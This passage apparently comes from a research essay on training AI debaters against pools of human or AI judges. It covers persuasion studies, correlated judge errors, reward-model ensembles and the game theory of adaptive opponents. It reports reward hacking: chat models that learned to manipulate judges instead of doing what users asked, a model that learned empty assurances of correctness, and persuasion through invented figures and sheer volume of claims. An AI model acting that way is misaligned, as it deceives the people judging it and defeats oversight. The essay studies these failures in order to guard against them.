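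Feinberg and Willer then tested arguments that did use the other side's values. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading about equal rights. Liberals supported military spending more when told that the armed forces help poor people overcome inequality. Some of the $c_i(x)$ in the formula were therefore clearly not zero.

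Whether this should lead a debater to target a group depends on how everyone else reacts. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) tested responses to a fictional presidential candidate with a progressive economic platform. Across two experiments with 4,138 people, conservatives liked the candidate more when he justified the platform with patriotism, family and tradition than when he spoke of equality and social justice. Moderates did too, which the researchers had not expected. If liberals support such a candidate anyway, the reframed speech is better for the whole pool.

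Results from language models are less favourable to reframing. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people found AI-written political messages somewhat more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, an effect that came mainly from the messages about fairness and loyalty. But in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use moral reframing were significantly less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could.

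These findings are largely compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Voelkel and colleagues, like many others who study reframing, compared one moral framing with another and found that appeals to a listener's own values persuade better than appeals to someone else's. Hackenburg and colleagues compared reframing with whatever the model would otherwise have said, which could include facts about the issue. The averages from Hackenburg and Margetts fit both results, with the general message ahead of the right appeal and the right appeal ahead of the wrong one. Moral values can therefore make a real difference to how people respond, even if appealing to them isn't the best way to persuade a mixed pool of judges.

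### More facts, but not truer ones

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Across the eight strategies tested, those that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. The hopeful view predicts this, since facts are available to every kind of listener.

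But the claims became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using a reward model to choose the most persuasive replies made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model probably makes false claims because it runs out of solid facts as it tries to produce more of them. This is still a problem for training, because rewarding persuasion gives the model no reason to leave out weak claims.

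Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI models with expert human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. The models' lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined, as we would expect if one style of argument works on nearly everyone. Human persuaders who relied on stories, questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

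The models' advantage came mainly from how much they said. When they were limited to the length and speed of human replies, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had trained against them. Across 13 experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could also barely tell which persuaders were misleading them. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05.

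So an argument can persuade every kind of listener because it contains a lot of information, or because it appears to. If volume impresses people whether or not the claims are true, its effect comes more from a weakness the judges share than from the quality of the argument. However, these listeners did not hear from an opponent with a reason to point out false claims, as judges in a debate would.

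Using facts may also be a less dependable strategy than the 2025 results imply. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instruction on Americans. In their first study, with 12,988 participants, it gave no overall advantage. It raised support by 19.6 points on immigration and 13.9 on the minimum wage, compared with 21.0 and 13.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. With the instruction, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three models became slightly more persuasive. A debater trained on verdicts wouldn't need the instruction, since it could learn from them how many facts to use.

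The most persuasive strategy also depends on whether the goal is to change opinions or prompt action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions. Telling models to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. A judge gives up nothing by reaching a verdict, and a verdict resembles an opinion more than an action, so the results on opinions are probably the better guide to debate.

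### Optimising for one judge and testing on others

Unlike these experiments, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had two AI systems argue in front of a judge. The researchers tested whether debaters tuned to please one judge would help other judges find the truth. Their models are now old, but the design is still useful. As in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read.

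Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive mostly through best-of-*N* sampling. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, standing in for the judge, picked the one it rated most convincing. They did not train the debaters' weights on the verdicts. In a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths, the more persuasive ones gained more from defending the correct answer. In debates between copies of the same debater, the judge was more accurate when that debater was more persuasive.

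Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in choosing the arguments, also became more accurate judges as the debaters became more persuasive, although they were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo overall. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters that used the best of 16 arguments, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. The human judges did not see debates between less persuasive versions, so their results show that people can learn from optimised debaters, but not that the optimisation helped.

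The benefit did not shrink or disappear with other judges, as we would expect if the debaters had won by exploiting peculiarities of GPT-4-Turbo. This supports the hopeful view, but the three AI judges were similar enough to share some faults. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker, and had to impose strict word limits to keep debaters from winning that way.

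The task also made honest arguments unusually easy to recognise. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, so the judge could trust some of the evidence without trusting either debater. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, accuracy fell because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they kept only the quotations, accuracy was higher than with both, so the arguments, which gave debaters the most freedom to persuade, made the judge less accurate.

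The choice of questions also helped, because Khan and colleagues used only those that every annotator with time to read the story had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. A persuasive debater with the right answer could therefore point to evidence that any informed reader would accept, whereas debaters arguing about the car ban have no story that settles the question.

### When no answer key exists

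On a factual question, agreement between different kinds of judge is evidence that an argument is right. Suppose each of three judge types accepts 70% of arguments for the true answer and 30% of arguments for a false one. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept 34.3% of arguments for the true answer and 2.7% of arguments for a false one. Given equal numbers of each, an argument that persuades all three is then almost 13 times as likely to support the true answer as a false one. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the ratio is only 2.3.

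The judges' agreement is much weaker evidence for an argument found through training than for one somebody wrote without such a search, because a debater in training tries many arguments and keeps those that win. If it tries 100 unrelated arguments for a false answer, each with a 2.7% chance of convincing all three types of judge, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that does.

For a question of value, we can't begin this calculation unless we can say what it would mean for a judge to be mistaken. We have to look at why the argument appeals to everyone. An argument about ambulance times might persuade judges who favor liberty, fairness or tradition, because all of them want people to survive heart attacks. It connects a value they share to a claim about traffic that the opponent can check. Arguments like this can narrow some disagreements about values to a question of fact,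 and in those cases a debater that looks for broad appeal is useful.

An argument can also win agreement by being bland. Everyone may accept that the centre should serve the people who live there, but the opponent can agree and add that those people need their cars. Debate discourages this more than ordinary preference training does, because the judge has to choose a side. A statement that both debaters could use earns a reward only if judges take it as support for one of them.

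An argument that persuades every kind of judge may be neither bland nor fair. Suppose the debater says the ban will mostly inconvenience suburban commuters. If every judge lives in the city and resents their traffic, liberty judges, fairness judges and traditionalists may all find this convincing. No commuters are in the pool, so no verdict reflects their objections.

In *The New Rhetoric*, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished arguments that persuade a particular audience from arguments meant to win the agreement of every reasonable person, whom they called the universal audience. This audience exists only in the speaker's mind, as an idea of what all reasonable people ought to accept, and speakers from different cultures imagine it differently. Because its agreement depends on what people ought to accept, not what they do accept, no count of verdicts can establish it. A debater that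 wins over every judge in a pool, even a very diverse one, has still persuaded only a particular audience.

They also noticed that everyone agrees on values such as justice only as long as nobody says exactly what those values require. This suggests a test for blandness. If a speech about "fair streets" wins equally often with every judge type, the developer could replace the phrase with a specific rule, such as exemptions for disabled drivers but not for shopkeepers, and measure the win rates again. If the win rates now differ between judge types, the judges had agreed on the phrase without agreeing on what the city should do.

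*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind trained to look for common ground directly. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting procedure uses these predictions to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it in response.

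The 5,734 participants in Britain preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Opinions within groups tended to converge after the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population produced similar results.

Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, to measure how closely the system's statements matched each group member's opinion. The successful statements kept the majority's position but included the dissenters' concerns, and the revised versions gave minority criticisms more weight than the minority's share of the group would suggest. So a search for wide acceptance can give a minority more influence than it would have in a simple vote.

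Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told *The Guardian* that this may not protect minorities too small to influence a group's statement, even when its consequences fall mainly on them. She also objected that participants had no chance to explain their feelings to one another, which can build empathy. The system doesn't check facts either, so a group could settle on a statement based on a common misconception.

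A debater has less reason than the Habermas Machine to accommodate dissent. The Habermas Machine is given each member's opinion and can change its position to meet an objection. The debater for the car ban has learned only what has won before, and it has to keep defending the ban. It might mention the shopkeepers' worries if that wins over judges who share them, but it can't propose keeping one street open to deliveries, even if every judge in the pool would prefer that to either side's answer.

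## Can a debater win the whole pool through a weakness the judges share?

Suppose the debater for the car ban invents a claim that the ban will save 41 lives a year, and the precise number impresses judges of every type. This claim persuades the whole pool, just as true evidence about ambulance times does, so training favours whichever wins more debates.

### Merit, shared bias and individual bias

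The formula for a judge's leaning in the previous section had a term $b(x)$ for how far an argument moves judges in general. This term combines the merit of the argument with any bias that the whole pool has towards it. If we separate the two and consider judges one at a time, judge $j$ responds to argument $x$ with

$$r_j(x)=q(x)+h(x)+u_j(x).$$

Here $q(x)$ is the argument's merit, $h(x)$ is the error that all the judges make about it, and $u_j(x)$ is the further error that only judge $j$ makes. For the invented number, $q$ is low and $h$ is high. A judge who is especially fond of statistics also has a positive $u_j$.

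Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this split to study panels of AI judges. Averaging over $n$ judges leaves $q$ and $h$ as they are, but the individual errors partly cancel. If those errors are independent of one another and of the shared one, the variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(h)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}.$$

As the pool grows, the debater gains less from playing to one judge's peculiarities, but it gains just as much from exploiting a bias all the judges share. This is also true of its average reward over many debates if the developer draws only one judge from the pool for each debate.

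Suppose a debater writes 100 speeches and keeps the one that the pool rates highest. Merit varies between speeches with a variance of 1. Each judge's error also has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is shared and 0.8 is individual. If all three parts follow normal distributions, this is what the winning speech's rating consists of, on average:

| Judges in the pool | Merit | Shared bias | Individual biases | Pool's rating |
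| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 2.76 |

The larger pool picks better speeches, but they also exploit the shared bias slightly more, because little besides merit and that bias can now lift one speech above another. The shared bias accounts for a fifth of the amount by which the chosen speech's rating exceeds its merit when there is one judge, and 96% when there are 100.

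This example favors the pool because the speeches differ much more in merit than in how well they exploit the bias. A debater that has already found the best evidence may have little room to improve on merit. If the variance in merit were only 0.1, about two-thirds of the winning speech's rating from a pool of 100 judges would come from the shared bias.

Afrin and Shihab also proved a limit on the damage. If the errors are normally distributed and $v$ is the variance of the average error, picking the highest-rated of $K$ candidates costs at most

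$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

in expected merit, compared with picking the best one. This grows slowly, since going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.73. But the proof assumes that the judges' errors stay equally well behaved as the search goes on. A debater that learns from each verdict may move towards exactly the arguments on which they don't.

A developer can't measure the judges' shared bias from their ratings alone. If we add any amount to an argument's merit and subtract the same amount from the shared bias, every judge's rating stays the same. Disagreement between judges therefore reflects only their individual biases, and a pool can agree completely and still be wrong. Measuring the shared bias requires outside evidence about merit. A single stronger judge is a poor substitute for that evidence, because the developer can't tell that judge's errors from errors shared by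 the whole pool.

### How many independent judges does a pool contain?

The correlation $r$ between two judges' errors is the fraction of their error variance that they share, which was 0.2 in the example. Putting it into the variance formula shows that $n$ such judges average out errors only as well as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. The pool counts as $n$ independent judges if $r$ is 0 and as one judge if $r$ is 1. As the pool grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so judges with a correlation of 0.2 can never be equivalent to more than five independent judges.

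*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for ten AI judges: five small open models with two sets of instructions each. On 1,133 pairs of answers where the better one was known, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.21. The formula gives $10/(1+9\times0.21)\approx3.5$ independent judges. On two other datasets, the same ten were worth 3.4 and 2.9 independent judges.

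Using models from more companies doesn't remove the weaknesses judges share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes on this task, and between 2.0 and 2.5 on three others. They all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Unanimous answers from independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

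In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same family had a mean correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different families. Hossain and colleagues also found no consistent effect of family.

Errors can be nearly identical when all the votes come from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled verdicts repeatedly from single models on a deliberately tricky test and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, the eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates would be worth barely more than one vote.

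More capable judges make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If each is wrong 8% of the time, then at that correlation, when one makes a mistake, another has about a 60% chance of making it too. A debater would find fewer weaknesses to exploit in this pool than in the pool of small models, but each weakness would work on more of the judges.

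For the same reason, $n_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't rank pools by accuracy. A majority vote of the three frontier models was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixture of eleven frontier and open models equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. The frontier models' errors had little in common with the open models' errors, so mixed pools, perhaps including people, may have fewer weaknesses that all the judges share.

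Judges that work in different ways can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which reason before giving a verdict, with Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not have been errors in the usual sense. Both kinds of judge tended to give lower grades than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that weren't in the instructions.

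People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same questions are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the calculation treated whatever most of 100 people had said as the correct answer, so it can't detect mistakes that most people make. Those mistakes would matter most to a debater facing a human pool.

### Ordinary errors and errors a debater looks for

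All of these figures describe errors on a fixed set of questions that nobody wrote to persuade the judges, whereas a debater chooses what the judges read. Suppose a phrase fools every judge but appears in only one of every 10,000 ordinary speeches. It would barely affect the measured correlation, and most test sets wouldn't contain it. But a debater that discovered it could use it in every speech.

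The correlation can also make a pool look more vulnerable than it is. Judges may share many errors on hard questions because they all lack the same knowledge, yet share none that a debater can cause through its choice of words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the general problem that a reward model can predict existing human judgements well and still be unreliable on the kinds of response that training favours.

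### Four rhetorical styles and 369 people

The best evidence that human judges of debates have an exploitable weakness comes from an October 2026 experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues. They used a language model to write 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to facts from the story. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used a style designed to exploit a bias. That side anchored the judge on an early piece of information, reasoned fallaciously, used professional-sounding jargon or argued at greater length.

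Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty, earning a small bonus if they were right. The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side accusing the culprit used them as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the shift reflects the style and not the truth of the accusation.

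The estimated shifts for individual styles were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, because each estimate relied on only some of the participants, and the experiment couldn't show whether one style worked better than another. The result is stronger evidence of a general sensitivity to presentation than of the effect of any particular style. The experiment also used only four stories, so the interval reflects differences between stories much less well than differences between participants.

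Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested the debates on six language models before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if its style persuaded at least one model and pushed none the other way. Otherwise, they had the model that wrote the debate rewrite it. This procedure selected for effects on AI judges, and the debates still moved people, as we would expect if people and models share some weaknesses. However, no participants saw the rejected debates, so we don't know whether those would have moved people just as much.

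An average shift of 8.6 points could mean that almost everyone became slightly more likely to favour the side using the style, or that a susceptible minority became much more likely to do so. In the second case, the weakness would belong to one type of judge. Participants may have differed in this way, since the 88 who correctly identified the side with the biased style chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But this doesn't show that noticing the style protected them, because they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

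Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63% versus 41%). Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. They were therefore comparing two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about what training selects is that the researchers chose the styles and told the model to use them. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same in every version, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or complain about padding. The experiment shows that judges reward these styles when nobody objects to them, but not that a debater would find them through training.

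### When gains carry over to a held-out judge

Developers often check for judge hacking with a held-out judge, which they use for testing but never for training. If the trained model has only learned one judge's peculiarities, its higher scores shouldn't carry over to another judge.

The earlier table shows that a held-out judge with the same shared bias reveals less overrating as the pool grows. On average, such a judge would rate the winning speech at its merit plus the shared bias. After a search against one judge, that rating is 2.13, far below the original judge's 3.55, so the check exposes most of the overrating. After a search against 100 judges, the held-out rating is 2.74 and the pool's is 2.76. The check therefore appears to confirm the pool's rating, although both are nearly half a point too high.

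Several recent papers on training or prompting language models report gains that pass this check. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that its method still came out ahead on four writing and chat benchmarks when GPT-4.1 replaced the usual judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) got similar gains from each of three training judges, as measured by a separate evaluator, although one of the three rewarded longer answers. These results make it unlikely that the models learned only one judge's quirks. But the results would look the same if every judge involved overrated confident prose, for example.

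*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) went a little further by comparing its judges with a person. It reports an improvement of 0.129 when a judge from another company scored the results and 0.069 when the original judge did. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judge's decisions. The other company's judge agreed with these labels 91.1% of the time on relevance and 80.0% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The sample is small, but the labels provide some evidence from outside the pool of AI judges.

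Gains can also carry over from one judge to another for a bad reason, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then trained three chat models, each against one small judge at a time, and had the reference judge score the results.

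Against judges that didn't reason, the chat models learned to earn nearly full marks while their scores from the reference judge fell. They had found weaknesses that the reference judge didn't share. Chat models trained against judges that reasoned scored higher with the reference judge too, but the higher scores didn't necessarily reflect real improvement. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these models and found that it consistently manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. Changing the reference judge's instructions to guard against this didn't help.

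The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 judging, the same chat model, a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The other two chat models did less well there, so several judges shared the weakness, but some models found it more easily than others.

How well a judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary responses did not predict any of this. The largest judge without reasoning scored 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, and the reasoning judge that led to the manipulation scored 0.86. It mattered more that the reasoning judges had learned by copying the reference judge's written reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without it, agreement was about the same, but the chat models no longer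 learned to do well with the reference judge. The copying may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards. If so, a pool of AI judges that all learned from one teacher would be especially vulnerable to a debater who exploits a shared weakness, even if each judge was instructed to hold different values.

Khan and colleagues' experiment used questions with known answers, so the benefits that carried over to other judges are easier to interpret. Without those answers, the researchers would have known only that the arguments also persuaded those judges.

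### Can averaging several reward models prevent it?

Training against several reward models at once, called an ensemble, is the closest thing to a judge pool that researchers have tested under heavy optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early test, found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. When the task was to pick the best of many sampled answers, combining the scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest one, prevented any visible decline in quality. With reinforcement learning, preventing the decline also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

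Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less hopeful result using human preference data. They pretrained the same language model five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. Their scores differed much more on responses from a model trained against one of them, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs. Many of the weaknesses exploited in training were therefore specific to individual reward models, and averaging can reduce those.

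Averaging several reward models reduced these errors. In a summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble drawn from five separate runs. Separate runs helped because reward models built on the same pretrained network had inherited some of the same errors.

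Even the members of the more diverse ensemble still shared some weaknesses. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers in list format to about half, although only 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers after training for factual accuracy. All five reward models scored these changes favorably. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the responses so far from the original data that the reward models were all extrapolating in the same wrong direction.

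Newer experiments support this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, with a reward equal to the probability that an evaluator would call the answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, as the model learned to insist without justification that its answers were right.

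Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and models from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still eventually collapsed. The model had found a way of writing that persuaded most of the evaluators to accept wrong answers. This is the clearest case so far of a model trained against several judges learning to exploit a weakness they share. However, all four evaluators were small by current standards, and no opponent stood to gain by pointing out that the assurances were empty. Adding an opponent may not fully solve the problem, since critics in debate training can learn to raise spurious objections.

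A pool can still help when its judges share some errors. Afrin and Shihab used five judge models to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem, all written by a very weak model. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and it overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose significantly better answers than the plain average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such gains by proving how quickly the average of many reward models converges as their number grows. But if the reward models all come from similar training runs, an error that every run produces will remain in the average however many models are included.

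In the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, outside evidence worked better than additional judges. They told the evaluator the correct answer to some of the problems and trained on the rest as before. Doing this for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the collapse. The model couldn't tell which problems these were, so empty assurances no longer worked reliably.

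A developer could similarly guard against invented figures, such as the number of lives saved by the car ban, by checking the figures in a small random sample of debates and cancelling wins that depend on false figures. That wouldn't help with an appeal to neighbourhood pride, which makes no checkable claim.

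## What does the opponent's reply do to these strategies?

So far, the opponent in the car debate has mostly given the same speeches regardless of what the debater for the ban did. In debate training, the opponent also learns from the same pool of judges, so an argument that often wins now may lose once the opponent finds an answer to it.

Write $W(x,y)$ for the expected wins of argument $x$ when the opponent argues $y$. The opponent wins the remaining $1-W(x,y)$, so it looks for the $y$ that makes $W(x,y)$ smallest. A debater that expects this should choose the argument that does best against its own worst reply:

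$$\max_x\min_y W(x,y).$$

Game theorists call this minimax play, and it can reverse the advice for a fixed opponent. In the earlier Borda example, the ambulance speech won 70% of debates and the freedom speech 60% when the opponent tossed a coin between its travel and shops speeches. An opponent that learns will drop the shops speech, which never beat the ambulance speech, and always give the travel speech. The ambulance speech then wins only 40% of debates, while the freedom speech still wins 60%, so the debater should go back to targeting the liberty majority.

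### Appeals that beat each other in a circle

Sometimes there is no single argument to settle on. Suppose both debaters can build their case around freedom, equal access or the old market, and that judges simply side with whichever appeal they like better. The pool contains equal numbers of three types:

| Judge type | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberty | Freedom | Equal access | Old market |
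| Fairness | Equal access | Old market | Freedom |
| Tradition | Old market | Freedom | Equal access |

Freedom beats equal access by two to one because liberty judges and traditionalists prefer it. Equal access beats the old market by the same margin, as the old market does freedom. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this among voters in 1785.

Whichever appeal a debater settles on, an opponent that has noticed can win two debates out of three. The debater can protect itself only by varying its appeal unpredictably. Suppose it uses freedom, equal access and the old market with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that two speeches with the same appeal have even odds. The opponent's chances of winning are then

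$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{with freedom:}\quad & \tfrac12+\tfrac{b-c}{6},\\
\text{with equal access:}\quad & \tfrac12+\tfrac{c-a}{6},\\
\text{with the old market:}\quad & \tfrac12+\tfrac{a-b}{6}.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are all at most one half only if $b\le c$, $c\le a$ and $a\le b$, so all three probabilities must be one third. If both debaters choose each appeal with probability one third, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. When the opponent can adapt, choosing at random raises the debater's guaranteed win rate from one third to one half, although it gained the debater nothing against a fixed opponent.

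Two debaters in training may never reach this mixture. If each keeps switching to whatever beats the other's latest appeal, they will move from freedom to the old market, then to equal access, then back to freedom. Depending on when the developer saved the model, it might talk only about freedom or only about the market. Training against a sample of the opponent's earlier versions should help, because an appeal then has to do well against all of them.

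If one appeal beats every other, both debaters converge on it. In the earlier median voter example, that appeal is equal access, even though liberty judges are the largest group.

### Opposite answers and the last word

These examples let both debaters use the same appeals equally well. When one has to defend the ban and the other has to oppose it, each has its own list of arguments, and one list may be stronger. Suppose the debater for the ban wins these shares of debates:

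| Speech for the ban | Against "freedom to drive" | Against an attack on the ambulance figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom to walk | 45% | 70% |
| Ambulance times | 65% | 50% |

If both debaters choose their speeches without seeing each other's, then in equilibrium the debater for the ban talks about walking 37.5% of the time and ambulances the rest, while the opponent gives each of its two speeches half the time. The debater for the ban then wins 57.5% of debates. The two debaters play equally well, so this advantage comes from the answer it defends and the judges in the pool.

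A reply normally comes after the speech it answers, however, so the opponent doesn't have to guess. It can answer the walking speech with freedom to drive, which leaves the debater for the ban with 45%, or answer the ambulance speech by attacking its figures, which leaves the debater with 50%. The debater therefore no longer gains by varying its opening and should always talk about ambulances. It loses 7.5 points by speaking first. In the cycle of three appeals, the second speaker would win two debates out of three.

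### Courting, exposing and copying

Targeting the majority is riskier when the opponent adapts. In the 60/30/10 pool, the targeted argument won 60.0% of debates against a fixed opponent, the hedged argument 59.7% and the cross-judge argument 58.0%. The targeted argument gives the 40% of judges outside the majority little reason to support the ban, so the opponent can aim its reply at them. If that reply lowers the debater's win rate with those judges from 30% to 29%, targeting falls behind hedging. At 25%, it ties with the cross-judge argument. These comparisons assume that a reply doesn't lower the other two arguments' win rates, which is optimistic for the hedged argument.

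The opponent won't always appeal to the neglected groups. When the debater uses the targeted argument, the earlier formula for persuadable judges, $p_i\,w_i(1-w_i)$, gives a weight of 0.096 to liberty judges and 0.063 to fairness judges. The opponent therefore gains more from fairness judges only if the same effort moves them about 1.5 times as far. That could easily happen if the first speech gave them nothing to weigh against the reply. But if the freedom speech already loses every judge outside the majority, the opponent already has those judges and must win over liberty judges instead.

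An opponent can attack a hedged argument by quoting its conflicting promises side by side. A debater that promises shopkeepers deliveries at any hour and residents a silent street can lose both groups this way. Combining compatible reasons, such as freedom to walk and access for people without cars, avoids this problem. If the opponent asks which hours a vague phrase like "part of the day" covers, the debater must disappoint some judges or look evasive to all of them.

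The opponent can also explain a coded phrase. In the earlier example, a slogan gained 15 points with traditionalists, who made up 20% of the judges, and lost 10 with every other judge who recognised it. Once the opponent explains the slogan, all the judges recognise it. Averaged over the pool, it then gains 3 points from traditionalists and loses 8 from the other judges, a net loss of 5. An opponent that is a copy of the debater should be good at spotting such phrases, because it has learned the same associations.

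When the debater exploits a shared weakness, the opponent can name the trick or copy it. Suppose the invented figure of 41 lives saved shifts a judge's leaning by $t$. If the opponent challenges the figure, the judge accepts the challenge with probability $r$, ignores the figure and penalises the debater by a further $k$ for making it up. Challenging therefore moves the judge back by $r(t+k)$ on average, while an equally effective invented figure about lost jobs would move the judge back by $t$. Challenging is better for the opponent only if

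$$r>\frac{t}{t+k}.$$

If $t$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 0.25, the judge must accept more than two-thirds of such challenges, or the opponent does better to invent a figure of its own. The two figures then cancel out and the win rate returns to its old level, so a developer who watches only the win rate will see nothing wrong. The opponent can also accuse the debater of a trick it never used, which works on any judge who doesn't check.

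### When competition brings out the facts

Some of these strategies depend on judges not knowing something. In the earlier example of money from the ban, the debater won every debate by refusing to say whether the money would go to the market or to buses. An opponent that knows the answer can tell the judge, and the debater then wins only 60% or 40% of debates.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied when rival persuaders reveal more than they would if they cooperated. They found that, in general, competition can make the outcome more or less informative. It won't make the outcome less informative if the information available to each persuader lets them bring about any outcome more informative than what the others already reveal.

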